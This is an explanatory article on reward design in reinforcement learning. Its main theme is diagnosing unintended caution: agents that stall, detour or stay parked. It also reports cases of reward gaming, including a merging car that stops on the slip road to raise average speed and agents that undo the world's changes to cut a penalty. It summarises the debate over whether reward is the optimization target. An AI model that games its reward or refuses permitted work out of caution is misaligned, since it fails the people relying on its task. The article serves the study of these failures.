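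| Incomplete description | The discount factor, step length or rules for ending an episode are missing |

Knox and colleagues treat failures of the top four checks as faults and failures of the others as warnings.

Several of these checks can catch excessive caution. To look for a loophole, a designer takes an episode with the unwanted behaviour, removes it while changing as little else as possible, and compares the returns of the two versions. If a car waits ten seconds at an empty junction and the version without the wait has a lower return, the reward function favours the wait. Double counting can also make an agent too timid. If a reward function penalises both collisions and repair costs, it penalises a dented bumper twice. The language model that drifted into echoing its prompts was similarly subject to several overlapping penalties.

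To check the preference order, Knox and colleagues chose two trips that nearly everyone would rank the same way. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. They could calculate the returns for both trips under nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return. This can happen when the rewards for covering half the route add up to more than the crash penalty.

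A car trained on one of those seven reward functions might still learn to stay parked. The designer would then know that the learner had failed to maximise its reward, because parking scores lower than even a guaranteed crash.

### How much risk a reward function accepts

Two of the nine reward functions ranked the trips correctly, but they could still tolerate far too many crashes. To measure this, Knox and colleagues added a successful drive and calculated the indifference point $p$ between driving and staying parked:

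$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{G(\text{parked}) - G(\text{crash})}{G(\text{success}) - G(\text{crash})}$$

Suppose a successful drive returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. The indifference point is then 50/60, or about 83%, which means five successful drives for every crash. Since the crash happens halfway, the distance driven per collision is

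$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{length of the route}$$

On a 10-kilometre route, driving earns more reward than parking as long as the car crashes less than once every 55 kilometres.

Knox and colleagues compared these distances with the records of human drivers. They made a rough estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 in the United States by applying a 37-fold increase in risk to the crash rate for that age group. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than the drunk teenager's. The strictest would still favour driving over parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine came from work on a racing game, so real-world standards don't apply to it.)

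The same calculation can show that a reward function makes a policy too cautious. With a time penalty of 0.1 per step, the delivery robot needs a 96% chance of a safe crossing before it leaves the path. If the shop's true loss from delay is 0.3 per step, the shop would accept an 88% chance. The robot therefore avoids the yard on days when the chance is between 88% and 96%, even though crossing would be better for the shop.

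### Would a realistic penalty stop the car from learning?

A designer who wants a car to crash no more than once per 100,000 kilometres has to set a very large penalty for crashing. If a successful 10-kilometre drive returns 10 and parking returns 0, a crash has to return about −100,000. Knox and colleagues consider the objection that such a penalty would keep a car that is still learning from moving at all. A car that succeeds on 90% of its drives would lose about 10,000 per drive on average, so it would stay parked and get no practice.

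They reply that a designer can start training from a policy that already drives fairly well, or use carefully designed shaping. They also point out that no single lenient penalty solves the problem, because the penalty a learner can bear depends on its skill. The next table shows the largest crash penalty at which driving is still worthwhile, with the same returns for success and parking:

| Share of drives that succeed | Largest bearable penalty |
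|---|---|
| 50% | 10 |
| 80% | 40 |
| 90% | 90 |
| 99% | 990 |
| 99.99% | 99,990 |

One proposal is to first define the true reward function, which reflects the risk tolerance people want on real roads. Training then starts with a small collision penalty and raises it to its true value as the driving improves. This leniency is temporary reward shaping, so it doesn't change which policy is best at the end.

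The timing matters because, as the table shows, raising the penalty from 40 to 200 while the car succeeds on 90% of its drives gives stopping a higher expected reward than driving. Knox and colleagues did not test the proposal, and they leave it to future work to show that agents can learn from reward functions that pass their checks. But their limited answer to the objection is sound, because an agent's need for a small penalty early in training doesn't justify keeping that penalty in the final reward function.

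### Scoring a reward function against people's preferences

Comparing two trips catches gross errors. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the idea into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks pairs of episodes, the reward function and discount factor rank the same pairs by return, and the score measures how well the rankings agree:

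$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs ranked the same way and $Q$ is the number ranked in opposite ways. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward function's ranking, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's. The score runs from −1 to 1. Potential-based shaping doesn't change it if all episodes start from the same distribution of states.

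Their example uses the returns of 10, 0 and −50 from above and adds a gamble with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash. The gamble's expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above parking, but most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

A reward function that ranked parking above a gamble people would take could also get 0.67. The designer has to look at the pair it ranks differently from people to see whether it rewards too much risk or too much caution. If the set of episodes contains only successes and crashes, even a reward function that is far too cautious can get a perfect score, because it also ranks successes above crashes. CARD, one of the automated methods in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, has this limitation because it checks whether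 successful episodes rank above failed ones before training on a new reward function. To expose excessive caution, the set of episodes also needs to include detours, early exits, idle episodes and gambles.

In a small grid task, Muslimani and colleagues found that scores from 12 varied episodes closely tracked scores from 1,200. They also asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions. The practitioners picked the one that produced the better policy 65% of the time without the score and 93% of the time with it.

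Choosing between two finished reward functions is easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. Six of them saw the score update after every change, and five saw only the returns. Agents trained on the first group's reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the second group's. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were small. The second group's standard error was also 20 percentage points, which is possible only if one person's reward function nearly always worked and the other four people's almost never did.

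Even with the score, people adjusted the weights 44 times on average. Muslimani and colleagues therefore developed a smooth version of the score, so that a program can learn a reward function directly from people's preferences. On three standard tasks, this version did as well as the usual training method or better.

### What trial and error does to a reward function

Most designers work by trial and error rather than with checks or scores. They train an agent, watch it, change the numbers in the reward function and try again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 experts, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward function this way. Knox and colleagues found the same method behind all eight driving papers for which they could learn how the reward was designed.

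The reward numbers may come to suit only one particular learner. Booth and colleagues tested this on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should be hungry for as few of them as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function for this task has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

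Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents went without hunger. Changing the discount factor or the learning rate almost completely changed the ranking, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. With one reward function, agents went at least four times as many steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8 as at 0.99.

They then gave 30 experts an hour to train the best agent they could. Twenty-two of them tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layouts. Of those 22, 15 had discarded a reward function that did much better with a standard algorithm. One of the 15 discarded a reward function that scored 138,092 with DDQN, a common algorithm, and submitted one that scored 1,031.

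Many of the experts' reward functions were wrong regardless of the learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues found the best policy for each reward function with value iteration, a method of repeated updates. These policies showed the intended behaviour for 83% of the reward functions when the food and water were close together, but for only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

One of the failures was a conservative policy. An expert had set the rewards at −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and 1 for neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever. The agent gets 0.3 on most steps there, while on a trip to the food it risks getting −1 for every step it is both hungry and thirsty. It has only about a 39% chance of reaching food nine steps away before it gets thirsty again, compared with about 73% when the food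 is three steps away.

Each reward looks sensible on its own, since being only hungry is better than being both hungry and thirsty. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of the experts reasoned this way, rating how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One expert said that a positive reward for being only hungry was a mistake, because the agent would stay at the water to collect it. The same expert's reward function gave a reward of 0.5 for being only hungry, and it failed when the food was far away.

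Tuning a reward function by trial and error can also hide the trade-off between caution and risk. Suppose a half-trained car refuses to move, and its designer halves the crash penalty until it drives. The lower penalty suits a driver that is still unskilled, but a skilled driver with the same penalty may take risks nobody wants. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the ones they tuned on, which would make this mismatch likely. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one that defines the task and one that helps a particular algorithm learn. The designer can then tune the second freely and judge the result by the first.

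### Finding the cause

Suppose a designer has noticed the delivery robot's detours and wants to know whether the reward function or the learner is causing them. Four tests help, starting with the easiest.

Designers can solve a small version of the task exactly. With a few dozen squares, value iteration finds the best policy in seconds. If that policy also makes detours, more training won't remove them. The solution can also expose programming errors, which is why PyTorch recommends trying an algorithm on toy problems with known best returns. But the small version has to keep the features that make caution worthwhile. A designer who tested the expert's four numbers only with food and water side by side would have found nothing wrong. The cases that reveal a problem don't always look difficult, either. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that searches for environments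 in which a reward function causes trouble, and one it found was a nearly empty road on which a self-driving car crashed.

The designer should solve the small version twice, once with the discount factor used in training and once without discounting. If only the discounted solution is cautious, the discount factor is the cause. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox lists discounting as a source of misalignment, alongside shaping and trial and error.

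The designer can start from a known good policy by writing a simple controller that crosses the yard and measuring its return under the reward function as written. With 2 slips in 100 crossings, the return of a single crossing has a standard deviation of 2.8, so the designer needs about 200 crossings for the 0.4 advantage over the path to be twice the standard error.

Training then continues from that controller. If the robot keeps crossing, the reward function supports crossing, and the original learner never discovered it. If the robot drifts back to the path and its return rises, the reward function favours the path. If it drifts back and its return falls, the problem is in the training algorithm. Adding the controller's trips to the training data isn't enough, because the agent that got stuck on a line stayed stuck even when the optimal policy collected its data. The value estimates also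 have to fit the controller before training resumes, or the first updates may ruin it.

Designers can check whether a robot responds to its rewards by varying the step cost. With 2 slips in 100, the rule that trades steps against risk predicts that the two routes are equally good at a step cost of 0.05. A responsive robot will therefore take the path at 0.02 and cross at 0.1. One that still takes the path at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 is stuck on that route. Doubling the step cost each time works best, because small changes often had no effect on the textbook grid.

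**Train longer or with a larger model.** This is the most expensive test, and the result needs careful reading.

### Caution that fades and caution that sharpens

The wolf that ran into a rock learned to hunt after more training, as one would expect if the problem was a lack of skill. But better learning can also make an agent stand still. Pan and colleagues trained agents to control one or more cars in simulated traffic. In one task, a car had to merge from a slip road onto a motorway where most cars imitated human drivers. The designers wanted to keep everyone's journey short, but they deliberately rewarded average speed instead, as a test.

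Agents with small neural networks merged, and the other cars slowed a little to let them in. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road and left it there. Motorway traffic no longer had to slow, so the average speed rose, but the average journey took much longer because the people in the stopped car never arrived. More training or a bigger network would be the wrong remedy here, though someone watching might try either one because the car seemed too timid to merge.

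The change came suddenly at a certain network size, so it was hard to predict from results with smaller networks. Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty reward functions in four environments. In five cases larger agents produced worse true outcomes, and in four of those the drop was abrupt. Finer control over a car's acceleration also lowered the true outcome, while the reward stayed about the same. In a version of Riverraid, longer training at first improved both the reward and the true outcome, then raised the reward while lowering the true outcome.

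In one of the five cases, agents that gave insulin to simulated diabetics were cautious in a more familiar way. Their reward function counted only the health risk. Larger agents reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar further but used more insulin. At the prices Pan and colleagues used, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. The larger agents used more extra insulin than that for each visit they prevented, so their treatment cost the patient more overall.

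So caution that fades with training points to the learner, and caution that sharpens usually points to the reward function. There are exceptions. The language model with a fixed length penalty kept cutting its reasoning shorter for 800 steps while its return fell, and that was a failure of learning. The designer therefore has to look at the return as well:

| With more training, the caution | The return | Likely cause |
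|---|---|---|
| Fades | Rises | The learner had not finished |
| Grows | Rises | The reward function favours caution |
| Grows | Falls | The training algorithm is pushing the wrong way |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | Either the policy is already the best or the learner is stuck |

In the last case, starting from a known good policy can settle the question.

Pan and colleagues tested whether a program could detect the change automatically by comparing each new policy with a trusted one, usually a smaller network whose results a person had found acceptable. Their detectors measured how differently the two policies would act in the same situations. For the merging task with average speed as the reward, two of the three detectors they reported gave a bad policy a higher difference score than an acceptable one only 53% and 55% of the time, barely better than chance. The third did so 71%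 of the time. Each detector did badly on at least one task, so none of them can replace a direct measurement of the outcome.

### Choosing a correction

If the reward function favours caution, the designer can change the ratio between the step cost and the terminal rewards. The new ratio should preferably come from real costs rather than more trial and error. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money. The US Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so avoiding a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $11.60. If a passenger's time is worth a hypothetical $20 an hour, a detour that removes this risk is worthwhile if it adds no more than about 35 minutes.

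People sometimes find it easier to state an acceptable failure rate than a penalty for failure. The designer can then set that rate as a limit and let the agent go as fast as it can within that limit. This also allows compromises that a step penalty doesn't favour. From square (3,1) on the textbook grid, raising the step penalty makes the best policy switch directly from the long route, which fails 2.6% of the time, to the short route, which fails 12.2% of the time. With a limit of 5%, the agent can take the short route in a quarter of its episodes, which cuts the average trip from 8.42 moves to 7.35.

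A common way to limit failures is to raise the failure penalty automatically while the agent exceeds the limit and lower it while the agent stays within it. Early in training the agent fails constantly, so the penalty climbs, and the quickest way to satisfy the limit may be to stop moving. Designers who use this method should start with a loose limit and tighten it gradually.

When an agent leaves capacity unused, the most direct correction is to reward throughput. The carrier robot took half loads because one dropped parcel forfeited the reward for the whole job. Suppose it instead works a fixed shift and receives a reward of 1 for each parcel delivered, forfeiting only the reward for parcels it drops. The robot then takes full loads, because they deliver 3.88 parcels per trip on average, compared with 2.97 for loads of three and just under 2 for loads of two. If the designer also penalises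 broken parcels, full loads remain best until the penalty for each is about ten times the reward for a delivered parcel.

The reward should depend on finishing the task. Knox and colleagues point out that a reward proportional to distance covered gives the same score to a taxi that always stops halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting out. Knox and colleagues would prefer the taxi that cancels. For agents that collect one easy component of the reward, PyTorch suggests multiplying the components instead of adding them. A robot that stands still then gets no reward despite a perfect smoothness score, because its progress score is zero.

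These changes are wrong when the reward function already favours the bolder policy but the learner hasn't found it. Lowering the penalty for a smashed parcel might get the robot across the yard, but it would also change what the robot does when the ice is dangerous. It is better to phase the penalty in, as Knox and colleagues propose for collisions, or to improve exploration.

The PyTorch checklist describes a typical case where an agent needs more exploration. The agent has an action that is useful only at the end, such as submitting its work. Because the work is bad early in training, submitting it leads to failure, and the agent may learn never to submit anything. One warning sign is a rapid early fall in the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. The designer can add a small reward for varied choices, use stronger noise at the start, as the mountain car needed, or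 give a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried.

A designer may also want to keep some caution for situations that nobody tested. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted in the training environment, not as a complete statement of it. In a new environment, the agent considers the different goals that would fit this evidence and avoids risky plans. It may therefore take a long detour around a type of terrain that its designer never thought about, even if the terrain is harmless. If the designer finds the detour unnecessary, they can add that terrain to the training environment and specify the reward for crossing it.

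## When an unrequested cautious policy is a fault

Two plausible arguments for leaving an unexpectedly cautious policy alone depend on premises that are often false. The first argument is that the reward function incentivized the caution, and the second is that too much caution is a safe mistake.

### The argument that the designer asked for it

1. The numbers in the reward function are the trade-offs the designer accepts.
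2. Training produces the policy with the highest return under those numbers.
3. So the designer asked for the caution.

If both premises are true, the designer has no complaint.

But designers often choose the numbers to make learning work, as they did when they tuned driving rewards by trial and error. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) describe another case in *SafeLife 1.0*. SafeLife is a grid game in which living cells spread and die by fixed rules. The agent earns 3 points for each living cell it adds to a marked square and loses them if the cell dies. Early in training, the agent often destroys its own patterns by accident. With a discount factor of 0.999, a cell that dies 20 steps after the agent creates it yields a net reward of 3 − 3 × 0.999<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.06, so the agent has little reason to build anything. With a discount factor of 0.97, the net reward is about 1.37.

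Wainwright and Eckersley therefore used a discount factor of 0.97. Smaller discount factors caused a different problem. The agents guarded so closely against immediate losses that they often got stuck in positions that kept a pattern from collapsing, and ignored what they could earn elsewhere. This conservative policy comes from a discount factor that nobody chose to express how much later points matter. At 0.97, a loss 100 steps away counts for less than 5% of its value.

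### A different reward can serve the designer better

Even a designer who knows exactly what they want may do better by giving the agent a reward function that differs from that goal. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* with simulated birds that search for worms. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible, so the obvious reward function gives 1 for each worm and 0 otherwise.

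In one task, a bird looks for a worm at the end of one of three corridors and sees it only when they are on the same square. The bird doesn't remember where it has already looked. Sorg and colleagues added a reward for actions the bird had not taken recently from its current square, and searched for the weights that led the bird to eat the most worms.

In another task, the bird can see the worm, but a dark room covers two squares in the middle of the map, and the bird can't tell which of the two it is on. With the obvious reward function, it kept entering and leaving on the same side, because its faulty model of the room predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. When the reward function also included a penalty for being in places where the bird's predictions were poor and a small bonus for trying new things, the bird took the long way around the room.

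| Bird | Steps per worm, hidden worm | Steps per worm, dark room |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 167 | 227 |
| Rewarded only for worms | about 116,000 | 72 |
| Rewarded with the tuned function | 13 | 11 |
| Comparison agent | 9 | 11 |

The comparison agent for the hidden worm keeps track of where it has looked, and the one for the dark room is the best agent that stays out of the room.

The designer in the dark-room experiment wants worms and doesn't mind dark rooms, but the reward function's weight on poor predictions is −0.963 and its weight on worms is only 0.267. It would therefore be wrong to read these weights as the designer's preferences. This bird gets more worms by walking around the dark room. A bird with a better model might do better by going through it, but Sorg and colleagues did not test one.

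The tuned weights didn't depend closely on one map. They worked almost as well when rounded to 0.25, −1 and 0.05, both in the dark room and on another map where a fan blew the bird away from the worm.

Sorg and colleagues did ask for this detour, as a defender of the argument could point out, because they chose the weights by simulating birds and counting worms. But they judged the detour by the worms it produced, not by the reward function. A designer who wants to know whether a detour is a fault has to judge it the same way, by its results.

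The benefit of a different reward function should also shrink as agents improve. In an experiment that varied how far ahead the bird could plan, the added reward made no difference to birds that planned eight or more steps ahead, enough to reach any worm on the map. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never needs a reward function that differs from the designer's goal. If they are right, a detour that helps a weak agent may become a fault when the designer gives the same reward function to a stronger agent.

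### Does training maximise the reward?

The other premise is that training finds the policy with the highest return. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) disputes the related idea that a trained network must pursue reward. He argues that rewards change a network by making certain actions more likely in certain situations. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. He expects that an agent rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin will mostly learn to put rubbish in bins.

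Even if he is right about this, that doesn't refute the premise. A delivery robot that has learned to follow the path without any concept of reward still gets the highest possible return if the yard is bad enough. The argument requires only that the policy have the highest return, whatever goes on inside the agent.

Another part of Turner's essay does cast doubt on the premise. Proofs that an algorithm will find the best policy usually assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. Turner points out that real agents don't, since one that did would soon destroy itself. The same lack of exploration kept the delivery robot on the path after one unlucky slip.

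In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the essay's claim to model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly and don't build a model of the world. A reply in *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion of the essay, argues that the claim fails even for these methods, because they can train a network that learns to pursue rewards by itself.

The reply describes a machine with two levers, where only the left one pays. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull left, and it keeps pulling left if the payout moves to the right lever after training. A network with a memory, trained the same way but on levers that sometimes swap, starts pulling right after perhaps five failures, although its weights haven't changed.

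So whether a trained agent follows the reward depends on the algorithm, what the agent can observe, and what it encountered in training. But memory may not be enough for a cautious agent. The network can detect a change when the left lever stops giving rewards. The path around the yard, however, still returns 8.8 after the ice has melted, so the robot's recent rewards don't indicate that it should cross. It would have to learn in training that occasionally trying the yard is worth the risk.

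The discussion also gives examples where the premise is closer to the truth. Some systems generate several answers from a language model and return the one that a reward model scores highest. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, searches ahead for moves with a high expected reward. If such a system is too cautious, the scores are a likely cause, though estimation errors can also be the cause.

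A designer who argues that they asked for the caution therefore has to show that the step costs and terminal rewards match real costs, and that no bolder policy has a higher return.

Turner's later essay *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* adds that different motivations can produce the same behaviour. Watching the robot take the path can't provide either piece of evidence.

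### The argument that caution is a safe mistake

A designer might accept all this and still leave the policy alone:

1. Every reward function leaves out something that matters.
2. A cautious agent does little damage when its reward function is wrong.
3. Missed deliveries are easier to put right than damage.
4. So if an agent has to err, it should err towards caution.

The best case for this view comes from inverse reward design, which treats a reward function as evidence about what the designer wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested it on grids called Lavaland. The designer writes a reward function for a world of dirt, grass and targets, but the robot then encounters lava, which the designer forgot to consider.

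The method assumes that designers tend to choose reward functions that work well in training. If $w$ is a candidate for the true reward weights, $\tilde w$ is the set of weights the designer wrote, and $\tilde\phi$ describes what the robot encounters on average when it follows $\tilde w$ in training, then

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here $P(w)$ is how likely the candidate was beforehand, $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at the job, and $Z(w)$ corrects for candidates that rate everything highly. There is no lava in training, so a candidate's weight on lava doesn't affect how well the candidate fits. The robot therefore remains uncertain about lava, even if the designer's function gives lava a weight of 0.

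The robot then samples several candidate reward functions and, at each step, plans using the one that gives the lowest reward. Suppose the candidates assign a square of unfamiliar ground rewards of −5, 0 and +5, and a detour around it reduces reward by 0.8. The square averages 0, so a robot that maximised its average reward would cross it, but a robot that plans for the worst case counts it as −5 and goes around. In the experiments, robots that planned for the worst case ran into lava less often than robots that maximised the reward function as written.

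Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the robot would avoid the square even if it held a giant pot of gold. They expect that robots will need to ask their designers follow-up questions.

This is good evidence for deliberate caution but much weaker evidence for caution that nobody planned. The Lavaland robot avoids ground that its designer's tests did not cover, whereas the delivery robot avoids ice because smashing the parcel loses it 200 times as many points as taking a step. The delivery robot's caution protects only the parcel. If someone plants a flower bed across its cleared path, the robot will drive through the flowers because its reward function doesn't include them.

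### What a penalty on side effects costs

Another way to make an agent careful is to penalise it for changing things it wasn't asked to change. SafeLife is designed to test this. It places green patterns unrelated to the task in the agent's way and measures how much the agent damages them compared with what would have happened if it had done nothing.

Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with PPO and penalized them for every cell that differed from its starting state, apart from the agent's own cell and its goals. The next table covers the task of removing red cells. Some boards stay still unless the agent disturbs them, while others also contain spawners, which keep producing new cells at random.

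| Board | Penalty per cell | Task done | Damage to green patterns | Damage divided by task done | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still | 0 | 76% | 0.27 | 0.36 | 26 |
| Still | 1.0 | 70% | 0.19 | 0.27 | 36 |
| Still | 2.0 | 53% | 0.10 | 0.19 | 31 |
| With spawners | 0 | 76% | 0.28 | 0.37 | 23 |
| With spawners | 0.5 | 70% | 0.23 | 0.33 | 7 |
| With spawners | 1.0 | 29% | 0.10 | 0.34 | 2 |
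| With spawners | 1.5 | 1% | 0.01 | too little done to tell | −1 |

The combined score applies a formula from Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, a later article by a company that makes software for tracking experiments, to these averages:

$$75 \times \text{task done} + 25\left(1 - \frac{\text{steps}}{1000}\right) - 200 \times \text{damage}$$

A do-nothing policy uses all 1,000 steps and scores 0.

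On still boards, the penalty worked as intended. At a penalty of 1.0, the agent lost 6 percentage points of performance but caused 30% less damage, and its combined score improved. On boards with spawners, the agent did less work as the penalty rose to 1.0, but it caused roughly the same damage per unit of work, so it had become less active without becoming more careful.

The results for navigation, where the agent only had to find an exit, were worse. Without a penalty, the agent reached the exit in 64.0% of attempts. A penalty of 0.1 cut this to 6.7%, and average damage was no lower (0.65, compared with 0.62 without the penalty).

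Weights & Biases tried a range of penalties and found a similarly abrupt change when agents had to remove patterns on boards with spawners. Below about 0.35, the size of the penalty made little difference. As the penalty rose above that, performance collapsed before damage fell, so no intermediate setting gave a good compromise. When agents had to create patterns on such boards, every agent in the sweep scored below zero, which is worse than a program that did nothing would have scored.

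Whether that last result supports caution depends on the formula's weights and the agents' skill. Under those weights, damage of 0.375 cancels the whole value of a finished task. If every attempt by these clumsy agents does more harm than good, they should not attempt the task, but an agent that stops trying won't become more skilful.

The penalty in these experiments is also crude. Wainwright and Eckersley chose it because it was easy to calculate, and did not expect it to work well on changing boards. Others have tested different approaches in SafeLife. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) trains a separate safety agent on the side-effect signal without changing the reward function. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) tries to preserve the agent's ability to earn a second, auxiliary reward, on the idea that an agent that keeps its options open will break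 less. The figures above therefore show how much one simple penalty reduces performance, and a better one could reduce it less.

### Standing still can do harm

A cautious agent can be expected to do little damage only if it has something harmless to fall back on. Wainwright and Eckersley give the counterexample of a driving agent that avoids side effects by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on. The agent may judge that letting go of the wheel is the least disruptive choice, and cause an accident.

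Comparing the world with its starting state also causes problems, because the agent is penalized for changes it did not cause. On the boards with spawners, this led agents to destroy new cells as they appeared, to return the board to its starting state. At a penalty of 0.5, disruption of these naturally changing patterns rose from 0.09 to 0.91, even though the penalty was meant to keep the agent from interfering.

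If the designer penalizes the agent for differences between the world and what would have happened without it, the agent may have a reason to undo its own good work, because the benefits also count as differences.

Inverse reward design faces the same difficulty. Planning for the worst case requires a reference point, because only differences in reward matter. If the designer sets the value of the starting position to 0 under every candidate reward function, a very uncertain robot tries to stay where it is. If the designer uses the average of what the robot encountered in training, the robot looks for a route like the ones it already knows. Using the training average worked best in Lavaland, probably because the robot could usually still find a familiar route. Using the starting position would be very dangerous on a motorway, because a very uncertain robot would try to stay still in traffic.

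Many tasks have a harmless default. For example, a delivery robot waiting at its depot blocks nobody, and the shop can send the parcel tomorrow. This is a good reason to prefer an overly cautious policy to a reckless one during a first trial. It is a weaker reason to keep the cautious policy for years, since small losses on every trip add up, and it doesn't apply if the parcel contains urgent medicine.

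An agent that seems cautious may also be incompetent. In SafeLife, many of the heavily penalised agents used all 1,000 steps without finishing the level, and Wainwright and Eckersley describe such agents as "too conservative or too inept" to do so. Their navigation agent had no memory and easily got stuck in loops at obstacles. On boards with spawners, the penalty varied so much for reasons outside the agent's control that it obscured the task reward. Lost and careful agents can both have low damage scores, so a designer who looks only at those scores may deploy a lost one.

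### Caution that disappears when the task changes

A cautious record can also give a false impression of how an agent will behave elsewhere. Suppose the delivery robot slips on 10 crossings in 100 and has learned the best policy for its rewards. It takes the path every time and has never smashed a parcel. Avoiding those slips is worth up to 20 extra steps, at two steps per percentage point of risk. The path takes only 8 extra steps here, but the robot would risk the crossing where the path took more than 20.

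Now the shop sends the robot to a larger yard, where the path takes 25 extra steps and the time limit is long enough to allow it. Under the same rewards, the best policy is to cross, even though this smashes one parcel in ten. A robot trained on yards of many sizes would start crossing as soon as it saw the larger yard, but one trained only on the small yard might keep taking the path until its designer retrained it.

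Changing the stakes has the same effect. If the designer retrains the robot for cheap parcels, with +1 for a delivery and −1 for a smashed parcel, the robot will take at most two extra steps to avoid the slips, so it crosses even the small yard. If the parcels become a hundred times more valuable but nobody updates the rewards, the robot is no more careful with them than before.

Caution that comes from a failure of learning is also unreliable. A robot that avoids the yard because of one unlucky slip may start crossing it after a few good trips, even if the ice has since become more dangerous.

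The dependence on a ratio does have one advantage. The designer can use the slip rate and the rewards to calculate where the caution ends, in this case at 20 steps, before sending the robot to a larger yard. The calculation is less reliable for a learned policy, which may switch earlier or later than the best one, so the designer should also test the robot in simulated yards with longer and longer paths. If the shop can't accept more than 5 smashed parcels in 100 on any yard, the designer should set that limit directly, because a limit set this way stays the same as the path gets longer.
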